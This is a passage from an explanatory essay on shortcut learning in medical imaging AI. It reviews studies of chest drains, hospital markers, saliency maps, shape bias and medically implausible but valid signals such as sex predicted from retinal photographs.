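A drop like this can happen even if a model has learned to recognize the disease. For example, journals may prefer to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, which would make the Spanish cases harder. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

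To see what the networks were using, the researchers drew saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. The researchers then swapped the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. In the pair they show, the swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient by about a million and divided the odds for the infected patient by about 280. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

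Some of the shortcuts also worked on the outside data. Infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in both collections, so a network that used position could keep some of its accuracy on the Spanish data without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing at other hospitals is not enough and that a model should be explained before it is used on patients.

For predicting performance, though, the same finding counts against a veto. The medically irrelevant feature worked in two separate collections, so a buyer who rejected it would have expected a bigger drop than the network suffered. Zech and colleagues make a related point about portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients too sick to move. A model that relied on signs of a portable machine might generalize well, because the practice is common, but still be of little use to a doctor who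 already knows how sick the patient is.

### Chest drains and refried beans

The chest drain shortcut comes from work on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) found that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in their data already showed a drain. Their network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, so it did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

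Both figures come from the same collection of NIH X-rays, so they show a failure on one kind of patient, not a drop in performance at another hospital. The comparison also doesn't establish that the drain caused the difference, because a collapsed lung that needs draining may be easier to see than one that doesn't.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports a more direct test. Earlier researchers had noticed that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women, and the proportion of patients with drains also differed by sex. The performance gap was statistically significant with the drains as they naturally occurred, but not when the data were balanced so that drains were equally common in both sexes. The drains therefore explained a large part of a gap that might have been attributed to differences between male and female bodies.

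Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which no knee could plausibly reveal (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). The AUROCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The models picked up differences in equipment and clinical site. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a network could correctly identify, more than 95% of the time, which center took a knee X-ray. If people near one clinic drink more beer than people near another, a model that recognizes the clinic can predict beer drinking better than chance.

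Dartmouth Health gives no results from other hospitals, so this case doesn't show a fall in performance.

### How researchers establish a shortcut

Each of these studies combined several methods because each method has a weakness. Comparing subgroups, as with the drains, is the simplest, but it requires someone to have recorded which patients belong to which group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the comparison misses failures that depend on image properties nobody recorded. Zech and colleagues met this problem within Mount Sinai, where a network could tell emergency X-rays from ward X-rays every time. The researchers had to look through the images by hand to discover that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines, one of which stored its images with black and white reversed. Subgroups also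 overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, warns that most comparisons treat race, age and tissue type as independent when they are related, so a performance gap that seems to come from one may come from another.

Editing an image avoids that difficulty, because the researcher changes one thing and leaves the patient the same. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built software, *RoentMod*, that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. The researchers took X-rays with no abnormal findings, added one disease at a time and ran the results through four publicly available models. All four raised their scores for diseases the researchers had not added. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by 20 to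 58 percentiles.

The edits sometimes changed more than the researchers had asked for. The software enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of the pictures where they had asked for some other disease, and in 92% of those where they had asked for fluid in the lungs, so some of the unexpected predictions may have been correct. Many of the links also make medical sense, since fluid in the lungs often results from heart trouble. A doctor could find it plausible that a model uses signs of one illness as evidence of another, but the model would still be wrong about a patient who has only the first.

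Researchers can use probes to look for shortcuts inside a network. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the answer from the network's activity at one stage of its computation, without changing the network. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, planted artificial shortcuts in training images and found that noise spread over the whole picture showed up in early stages, while a mark in one place showed up in late stages.

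Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, applied the method to real shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. With 17 probes, they found that confidence about collapsed lungs rose sharply in the late stages, as they expected for an object in one place, such as a drain. But it rose for patients with and without drains, and the visible signs of a collapsed lung are also in one place, so the rise may not have come from the drains. The final probe scored 0.840 on patients with drains and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than in 2019.

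Even that gap is hard to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without collapsed lungs by drain, and a model that detected only drains would score 0.5 within each group, because the patients in a group either all have drains or all lack them. But the drain labels for the patients without collapsed lungs came from another network, and three of the five images the researchers examined closely had drains that the labels missed. The study gives some reason to suspect that MedCLIP uses drains, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the drains.

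A probe can also find information that the network holds but doesn't use. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, stress the difference between detecting an attribute and using it, because networks can detect sex, and even race, in images where experts see no sign of them. Their method compares the suspect network with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute. The suspect network is probably using the attribute if it depends on the same image regions as the attribute network and the balanced network doesn't.

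Testing a model on another hospital's data measures what a buyer cares about, but a drop in performance there doesn't identify its cause. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer. A hospital shortcut is unlikely to explain that drop. The strongest cases, such as the COVID-19 networks, combine a drop on outside data with an image edit that shows what the network depended on.

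### What happens when researchers remove the shortcut

If implausible features cause failures, removing them should improve performance on new data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested this with fluid around the lungs as the disease and the patient's sex as the shortcut. They chose training X-rays so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them. An ordinary network trained on these scored 0.79 on test patients among whom sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and 0.46, worse than guessing, on test patients among whom the training pattern was reversed.

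The simplest remedy was to show the network the rare combinations more often during training, so that sex no longer predicted the disease. This raised the score on the reversed data to 0.84. The best of the more elaborate methods, which also penalize the network for mixing information about sex with information about the disease, reached 0.85. After simple rebalancing, a classifier could still identify the patient's sex from the features used for the diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 54% after one of the best elaborate methods. Someone who inspected only these features would have rated the rebalanced network worse, even though it performed almost as well.

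Few hospitals would reverse a pattern so completely, so 0.46 is closer to a worst case than a forecast. A shortcut can also do little damage when the pattern behind it is weak. In a parallel test with handwritten digits, where line thickness was the shortcut, the remedies brought no substantial gain until thickness matched the answer in more than 85% of the training images.

Cooke and colleagues tried a different remedy by adding their edited X-rays to the training set. On outside data, the new model beat one trained only on the real NIH X-rays for five of six diseases, by 1% to 11%. But models trained on much larger collections did better still on outside data, even though they reacted more strongly to unrelated diseases. Some of those collections may have included X-rays from the test hospitals, which would make the comparison unfair. If the comparison is fair, a buyer who chose the model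 with the fewest shortcuts would have got one that did worse on outside data.

These remedies work best on shortcuts that someone has already identified. Rebalancing by sex requires knowing every patient's sex, and researchers can't rebalance for a property they haven't noticed. When the Dartmouth researchers tried to remove the clues in their knee X-rays, the models used others, and the attempts were only marginally successful.

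### The missing rate

The famous cases show that implausible features can lead to failure. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers didn't choose them at random. DeGrave and colleagues picked COVID-19 models because the training data confounded the source of the images with the disease about as badly as possible. The Dartmouth researchers chose absurd targets on purpose. In Zech and colleagues' study, the largest drop in performance came from combining data from two hospitals whose pneumonia rates differed almost thirtyfold. A developer whose odd-looking model works at another hospital also has little reason to investigate it, and a journal has little reason to publish the result.

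DeGrave's team looked for the shortcuts after seeing the models do badly on new data, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. This order matters because people who know that a model has failed will search it for something strange and often find it, while few people search successful models as hard. The team audited hundreds of models, but these were variations on one design, so they are much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate cases would be.

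For the diagnostic test described earlier, we needed to count four groups: plausible models that work elsewhere, plausible models that fail, implausible models that work, and implausible models that fail. The radiology cases are examples of the last group and provide very little information about the other three.

Zech and colleagues' count is the closest result to a failure rate. In all five of their comparisons, a network scored lower at a hospital outside its training data than it did where that data came from, and three of the drops were larger than chance would easily explain. However, the five comparisons involve only three networks, and the two inconclusive ones both depend on the 39 cases from Indiana. The count also covers pneumonia networks in general, with no separate figure for those whose mechanism a radiologist would have called plausible.

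Surveys of existing models avoid part of the selection problem, because the researchers didn't choose the models for having failed. Cooke and colleagues found signs of shortcuts in all four models they tested. Pedersen and colleagues cite a survey of six models of MedCLIP's general type, all of which did better on X-rays with drains. They also cite a comparison of network designs on four large collections of chest X-rays, in which no design performed consistently from one collection to another.

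If shortcuts are that common, a buyer learns less from finding one than the famous cases suggest. Suppose 99% of models that fail at a new hospital rely on some medically irrelevant feature, as do 95% of those that work there. Finding such a feature would then raise the buyer's estimated odds of failure by only about 4%. A buyer would learn more by asking how heavily the model relies on the feature and whether the feature will mean something different at the new hospital.

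To supply the missing rate, a study would start with a complete list of models, chosen before anyone knew how they performed at other hospitals. The list could include every chest X-ray model a regulator cleared in a given period. Researchers would use the same edits and probes on each model to find out what it relied on. Radiologists who hadn't seen any results from other hospitals would then judge whether each mechanism was plausible. Finally, the researchers would test every model at the same set of new hospitals, count failures by a standard fixed in advance, and compare plausible with implausible models that had similar scores at their original hospitals.

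The better the radiologists' judgment, the fewer models such a study needs. For the strict experts in the earlier example, 33% of the plausible models failed and 75% of the implausible ones did. About 45 models, divided equally between the two groups, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual significance level. If the true failure rates were 30% and 40%, the study would need about 700 models.

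## Do models that use the evidence people use generalize better?

Researchers can also run an experiment in which they train some models to depend on the evidence experts use, train others without that constraint, and test both on data from elsewhere. If a plausible mechanism makes a model generalize, the first group should do better, and the models that agree most closely with the experts should do best.

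### Teaching X-ray models to ignore what doctors ignore

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) ran this experiment in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expecting it to succeed. They took pictures with the relevant region marked and tried several ways of making a network ignore the rest.

Training normally lowers one number, the classification error C. A method called GradMask adds a penalty for depending on the wrong part of the picture:

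L = C + λ‖(1 − m) · ∂|s₁ − s₀|/∂x‖

x stands for the pixels, and m is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it. The network gives a score s₁ for "diseased" and s₀ for "healthy", and the derivative measures how much the gap between them would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Multiplying by 1 − m keeps only the derivatives for pixels outside the region, the double bars combine them into one number, and λ sets that number's weight in L. The network can lower L by making fewer errors or by becoming less sensitive to the irrelevant pixels.

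An older method, Right for the Right Reasons, uses a similar penalty. Two others penalize the network when its internal activity differs between a picture and a copy with the pixels outside the region scrambled. One measures the difference directly, and the other trains a second network to detect it. The simplest method trains the network only on the scrambled copies.

The researchers first trained networks to tell artificial pictures with one cross from those with two. The training pictures also had a small box, in the bottom right corner if there were two crosses and in the bottom left if there was one. The test pictures swapped the corners. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0 because it relied on the box and ranked every pair backwards. The penalties stopped networks from relying on the box, though some made training unstable. The researchers measured agreement with the experts by dividing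 the area shared by the marked region and the most highlighted pixels of each saliency map by the total area the two covered. Networks with more overlap had higher AUROCs.

They then built two similar traps from real X-rays. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from a Spanish collection and 10% from the NIH, and the test data reversed those shares. The marked region was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two sources differed most. For pneumonia, the trap was the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the patient, front to back or back to front, and radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of disease. The results are averages over ten training runs.

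| Training method | Enlarged heart, AUROC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled pictures only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Matched internal activity | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Second network as opponent | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

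Several methods helped, with large gains on pneumonia. But the method that raised the pneumonia score most, from 0.20 to 0.68, had the lowest overlap with the radiologists' boxes, while GradMask tied for the highest overlap and did no better than guessing. On enlarged hearts, the three methods that raised the AUROC also raised the overlap, although the scrambled-picture network had slightly less overlap than the ordinary one when measured with two other kinds of saliency map. When Viviano and colleagues compared individual training runs, they did not find the correlation they had seen with the crosses in either set of X-rays.

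The pneumonia result is a weaker test than it looks, because no method produced much agreement with the radiologists. Overlaps were between 0.02 and 0.08, so the result can't show how a network would perform if its map matched the radiologists' boxes well. It does show that a network can improve greatly while its map still matches the boxes poorly. An ordinary network trained without the trap had an AUROC of 0.76 with an overlap of only 0.10.

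The training also hurt performance when there was no shortcut to avoid. With balanced data, matching the internal activity lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. GradMask made almost no difference to either. A developer would therefore want some reason to expect a particular shortcut before training a model to avoid it.

### Saliency maps as a warning at a new hospital

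Doctors who use a model need to know when its answer about a particular patient is wrong. Some systems show a saliency map beside each answer so that doctors might notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether the maps can give that warning.

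They trained two models on NIH X-rays. One was a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small patches of the picture, and the other was a vision transformer, which can relate distant patches at every stage. They tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the models made yes-or-no decisions on up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model.

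Both models still ranked patients well at the new hospitals. The convolutional network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings it shared with Stanford, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those it shared with Hanoi, where the labels were more reliable. But 64% of its positive calls were wrong at the NIH, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi. A warning sign that identified these false positives would be valuable.

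The researchers scored each map by its anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the highlighting that falls on the chest divided by the share of the picture that the chest fills. If 80% of the highlighting falls on a chest that fills half the picture, enrichment is 1.6. Highlighting spread evenly over the picture gives an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

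They then built an error detector from two signs of the model's confidence: how far its score was from the cutoff for a positive call, and how well its answers agreed on an X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and tested it on the other half and at the new hospitals. The table gives the convolutional network's results for positive calls. AUROC here is the chance that a right call scores higher than a wrong one.

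| Hospital | Distance from cutoff alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, the changes were all between 0 and +0.005. The upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals for the gain were below 0.011 for both models at every hospital.

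Adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because enrichment predicted the opposite there of what it had predicted at the NIH. Among NIH positive calls with equal confidence, those with more highlighting on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector counted enrichment against a call. In Hanoi, calls with more highlighting on the chest were more likely to be right. Chapagai and colleagues found the same reversal with two other ways of drawing the maps. When they refitted the detector with Hanoi's own labels, enrichment counted in favor of a call, but the gain was only 0.009 and could have been due to chance.

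Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of diseases. Suppose maps for enlarged hearts always concentrate on the chest, and the model's calls of enlarged hearts are mostly wrong at one hospital and mostly right at another. Enrichment will then seem to predict errors at the first hospital and right answers at the second, even if the maps for right and wrong calls are identical. When each finding was examined separately, enrichment barely beat chance at distinguishing right calls from wrong ones, with a typical AUROC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Some of the "wrong" calls at the NIH may also have been right, because the labels there came from written reports and contain mistakes.

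For the diagnostic test described earlier, we can call a map plausible if its enrichment is in the top half for that hospital. In Hanoi, 43% of all positive calls were right, compared with 50% of those with plausible maps, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. At the NIH the ratio was about 0.95, so positive calls with plausible maps were very slightly less likely to be right than positive calls overall. In Hanoi, choosing the more confident half of the calls instead gave a ratio of about 1.8.

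The convolutional network's design helps explain why its maps added so little. Before negative values are removed, the numbers in a map add up to the network's score for the disease, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore shows how the evidence behind the score is spread over the image, and confident predictions have strong evidence in the chest whether they are right or wrong.

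Enrichment is a coarse measure of plausibility because anywhere within the chest counts as a sensible place to look, including a chest drain or a rib. A finer measure, whether the peak of a model's map fell inside the radiologists' outline of a finding, also gave inconsistent results. At Stanford, the convolutional network's peak fell inside the outline for 69% of the findings it detected, compared with 54% of all outlined findings. The transformer's peak did so for 15% of the findings it detected, compared with 37% of all outlined findings, so its map was less likely to point to the disease when the model had detected it.

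Enrichment was useful only for detecting missed diseases. With labels from Stanford, adding it improved their detection there by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. A hospital would need its own confirmed diagnoses to do this, and the researchers think those diagnoses would be better used to adjust the model's cutoffs. The study shows that the maps were poor guides to which of a model's answers to trust, but with only two models, it can't show whether models with more plausible maps generalize better than others.

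### Shape and texture in photographs

Pictures with conflicting cues can show which evidence an image model uses, without the need for saliency maps. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) had people and networks classify pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

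The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A network trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81% and performed better than the ordinary network on almost every kind of distortion tested except blur. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60%, compared with 76% for the ordinary network. A network trained on both kinds of picture and then tuned on the ordinary ones reached 77%. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to the use of shape, but repainting also exposed the network to far more varied pictures, which could have helped by itself.

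Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested the claim on 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet, using different training methods. With few exceptions, networks with more shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs. Shape bias didn't generally help on corrupted pictures either. It was associated with better recognition of sketches, cartoons and similar pictures, at least among networks without adversarial training (training on pictures deliberately altered to cause mistakes). This makes sense because a sketch keeps an object's shape but loses its texture. Among the adversarially trained networks, those that balanced shape and texture about equally did best on sketches and on new deliberate alterations.

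These correlations come from networks that mostly weren't designed to use shape, so they don't show what would happen if someone increased its use in a better way. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tried to increase it by imitating how eyesight develops. Their networks began training on blurred, faded pictures with little contrast, which gradually became clearer, as human vision does between birth and age 25. On 1.5 million photographs, one version's shape bias was 70%, up from 34% with ordinary training, and its accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. Another version's shape bias reached 83%, but it lost about four points of accuracy. On pictures heavily distorted by noise, blur or bad weather, this second version was right about twice as often as the ordinary network.

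This is the best evidence that robustness can rise along with human-like use of shape, but it leaves open whether using shape causes the robustness. The training included blur, so the gains on blurred pictures may partly reflect practice, but it didn't include snow or random noise. The contrast part of the training raised both shape bias and robustness the most, which is consistent with a causal link but also with the training affecting each separately.

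Lu and colleagues also found that a high shape bias doesn't always mean that a network recognizes shapes. They tested networks on pictures in which parts of a natural scene form a larger shape, as when trees and rocks outline an animal. A network trained on repainted photographs named the hidden shape only 14% of the time, despite its high shape bias. The ordinary network was right 9% of the time, and the best of their own networks was right 36% of the time.

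Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question the conflict test itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They point out that shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same 80% score as one that recognizes 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures. The score can therefore rise simply because a network has become worse at recognizing textures. People also disagreed about which textures many of the pictures contained. When Kim and colleagues used cleaner pictures and scored the two abilities separately, ResNet-50 networks that were better at recognizing either shapes or textures were more accurate on ordinary photographs. This weakens the finding that relying on shape lowers accuracy, but they did not compare the new scores with performance on data from other sources.

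In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize the conflict pictures for spreading texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage with networks. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them toward shape. Burgert's team instead removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes. People kept 98% and 76% of their accuracy in the same tests. By this measure, the network depended mostly on small shapes, and only slightly more on texture than on overall outline.

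Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on other kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on color, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which is a reasonable way to tell a field from a housing estate. A reviewer who concluded from the photograph experiments that relying on texture is a bad sign would misjudge a good land-use model.

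### Misleading maps or the wrong evidence

The weak link between human-like evidence and generalization has two possible explanations. Saliency maps and similar measures may not accurately show what a model uses, so a model could rely on the same evidence as experts without appearing to. Or the measures may be accurate enough, but relying on that evidence may not be what makes a model generalize. Better measures would make plausibility more useful only if the first explanation is right.

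In Viviano and colleagues' experiment with pictures of crosses, saliency maps clearly misrepresented what one network had learned. The network was trained only on scrambled pictures, which contained no intact box, so it couldn't have learned to use the box's position as a clue. It did generalize, but its saliency maps still highlighted the box. In the 2026 hospital study, different methods of drawing maps also disagreed about the same decisions. For the convolutional network, the rank correlation between the enrichment scores from two of the methods was as low as 0.06 at one hospital. The maps weren't arbitrary, though, because those from the main method changed completely when the researchers randomized part of what the model had learned.

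Research on text gives evidence for both explanations. In explanation regularization, people mark the words that justify each label, and training penalizes a model when its attributions, which are like a saliency map over words, fall on other words. *ER-Test* (2022) describes the hope that the model will then solve the task as people do. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) checked whether it does in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained models to tell favorable from unfavorable sentences in film reviews, then tested them on reviews from other sources.

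When the penalty used attributions from the model's last layer, agreement with the marked words rose from 36 to 79 on a scale of 100, and average scores on all four outside collections rose by between 0.2 and 2.1 points. These results don't show that relying on sensible words helped, because five other measures of reliance on the marked words showed little or no change. Training had changed the last layer to satisfy the penalty, but the model still used other words in earlier layers, where the penalty didn't reach. Average scores rose mostly because fewer training runs turned out badly.

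Ferreira and colleagues then forced a change throughout the model by requiring close agreement on a measure that covers every layer. This time all the measures showed more reliance on the marked words, so misreporting is an unlikely explanation for the results. The average score fell on all four outside collections, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. This is the most direct evidence that relying on the words people mark can make a model worse on new data, but it comes from one task and one underlying model. The score on the original source fell even more, by about 3 points, so the model became less accurate everywhere, and its losses were no larger on new data. When the researchers enforced agreement on a different measure, the average score on one outside collection dropped from 91 to 76.

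People may mark just enough words to justify a label, and a model limited to those words would lose useful context. X-rays raise a similar difficulty, because the region an expert marks isn't the same as the evidence the expert finds in it. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring* acknowledges that its masks did nothing about misleading features inside the marked region. In *Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization* (2022), a study of lung nodules, restricting the X-rays to the lungs, which doesn't require a saliency map, made the models worse on both familiar and outside data. When the researchers also faded out the ribs, the same restriction improved results on outside data. A radiologist knows to look at the lungs and disregard the ribs that cross them, but the restriction alone left those ribs in the images.

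The photograph experiments bear mainly on the second explanation, since they infer what a network uses from its answers to altered pictures. The dispute over shape bias shows that these inferences can be wrong. In one experiment, Gavrikov and Keuper tested evidence that people hardly use by filtering photographs until only the finest detail remained, which looks mostly like noise to a person. Networks that could still recognize some of these pictures tended to do better on ordinary photographs, corrupted ones and sketches, though the benefit leveled off and they did worse against deliberate alterations. Even the best networks recognized only about 9% of the filtered pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the fine detail may be a shortcut shared by the test collections, but they think it unlikely that so many different collections would share one.

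## When have implausible correlations proved valid?

Gavrikov and Keuper's filtered photographs are one example of useful evidence that means nothing to people. Medicine has better-documented cases of models that relied on something experts had never noticed or had thought impossible, and researchers have had years to follow them up. Some of the correlations held on new patients. Others were real but depended on how hospitals take images or treat patients. These cases include some implausible models that work, and we can learn very little about such models from the radiology failures.

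### Sex from photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 both on 12,026 British volunteers and on 999 patients of an American screening service.

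Specialists had not known that the retina reveals a person's sex. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) write that predicting sex from these photographs was "previously inconceivable" to them. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) report their colleagues' guesses at an explanation, which ranged from the layout of the blood vessels to traces of mascara. A network that relied on mascara would fail on women who didn't wear any.

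Poplin and colleagues expected their results to carry over to other data because the results were consistent in both test groups. But both groups came from the same sources as the training photographs, so neither test was out-of-distribution. Other teams have since trained their own networks, including Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* and Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*.

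| Study | Training photographs | Test patients | AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | British volunteers and American patients | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | British volunteers | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 | Singapore residents | 0.94 |
| Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 | Vancouver patients | 0.73 |

The correlation therefore exists in several populations. But each of these teams tested its network on the same kind of photographs it was trained on, which doesn't show whether a network trained in one place would work in another. Korot and colleagues tested this by running their network unchanged on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, still above the 54% it would have scored by calling everyone female. Nearly all of the drop came from patients with disease at the fovea,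 the center of the retina, who were rare among the volunteers. The network was right for 69.4% of these patients and 85.4% of the others.

Researchers have also tested some of the explanations. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a visible patchwork in the retina. Dieck and colleagues tried their network on 36 retinal photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome and so can't have the patchwork. It classified 33 of the photographs as female, so it was probably using some other feature.

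Delavari and colleagues had more success. They studied saliency maps and photographs altered to shift their network's prediction towards male or female, and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. Nine of these appeared in a set of 100 new photographs, and five of the nine appeared again in another 400. Men's blood vessels, for example, were longer in total and had more branches. The researchers then spent about 15 minutes teaching the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists picked the man's retina out of a pair 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Afterwards, they picked it 65.9% of the time.

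Part of the signal therefore comes from ordinary anatomy. But each of the five differences was less than a third of a standard deviation, so they are unlikely to account for an AUROC of 0.97, and nobody has yet explained the rest of the signal.

### Atrial fibrillation from a normal heart tracing

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. It often comes and goes, so a patient who has it can still have a normal electrocardiogram, a brief tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Attia and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect the condition from tracings that showed a normal rhythm. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that they used records from more than 180,000 patients and that the AUROC was 0.87. The network flagged 79% of the patients who had atrial fibrillation and 20.5% of those who didn't. In the test, 8.4% of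 patients had the condition. At that rate, a flag raises a patient's chance of having it to about 26%, and no flag lowers it to about 2%.

Noseworthy and colleagues then tested the network on about 1,000 new patients at risk of stroke, who wore heart monitors for up to 30 days. The monitors detected atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 patients the network had rated high-risk (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 rated low-risk (1.6%). This is good evidence because both groups wore the same monitors and the network made its predictions first. They also found more atrial fibrillation among screened high-risk patients (10.6%) than among similar patients given usual care (3.6%). That comparison is weaker because the trial was not randomized and closer monitoring would detect more cases in almost any group.

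Atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age, so a network that only detected signs of age in the tracing would also have sorted the patients this way. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular diseases* describes a later comparison by Khurshid and colleagues that makes that explanation less likely. In patients from two Boston hospitals and the UK Biobank, a similar network improved on the predictions of CHARGE-AF, a risk score that already includes age.

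Cardiologists' explanation, according to *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation*, is that disease in the heart's upper chambers leaves subtle signs in the tracing even while the rhythm is normal. This is plausible, but it doesn't specify which signs the network uses, and those signs could affect how well it works as a screening test. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, found that performance was especially high when the data included tracings taken after a patient's first recorded episode. Those tracings might show the effects of treatment, which undiagnosed patients haven't had.

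### Fat cells beside a tumor

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* describes a network that predicted patients' survival from microscope slides of their tumors. To find out what the network was using, the researchers grouped small patches of tissue that looked alike and compared the network's risk scores for each group. The top group scored 2.76, and the next highest scored 0.97. Patches in the top group showed tumor cells next to fat, so the researchers called this the tumor adipose feature. Pathologists could then check for the feature without the network, and the amount of it in a patient's slides strongly predicted survival by itself.

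They then asked five people whether each of 200 patches contained the feature. Two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and three people from outside the specialty did slightly better. Pathologists who can recognize the feature can test whether it predicts survival in any collection of slides, regardless of what else the network may have learned.

Another group had meanwhile noticed almost the same feature by eye. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* explains that they count a colorectal tumor as positive if at least five of its cells touch fat cells with no other tissue in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the two features and finds them strikingly similar. It also cites evidence that such tumors depend on fat metabolism, which would help explain why contact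 with fat is a bad sign.

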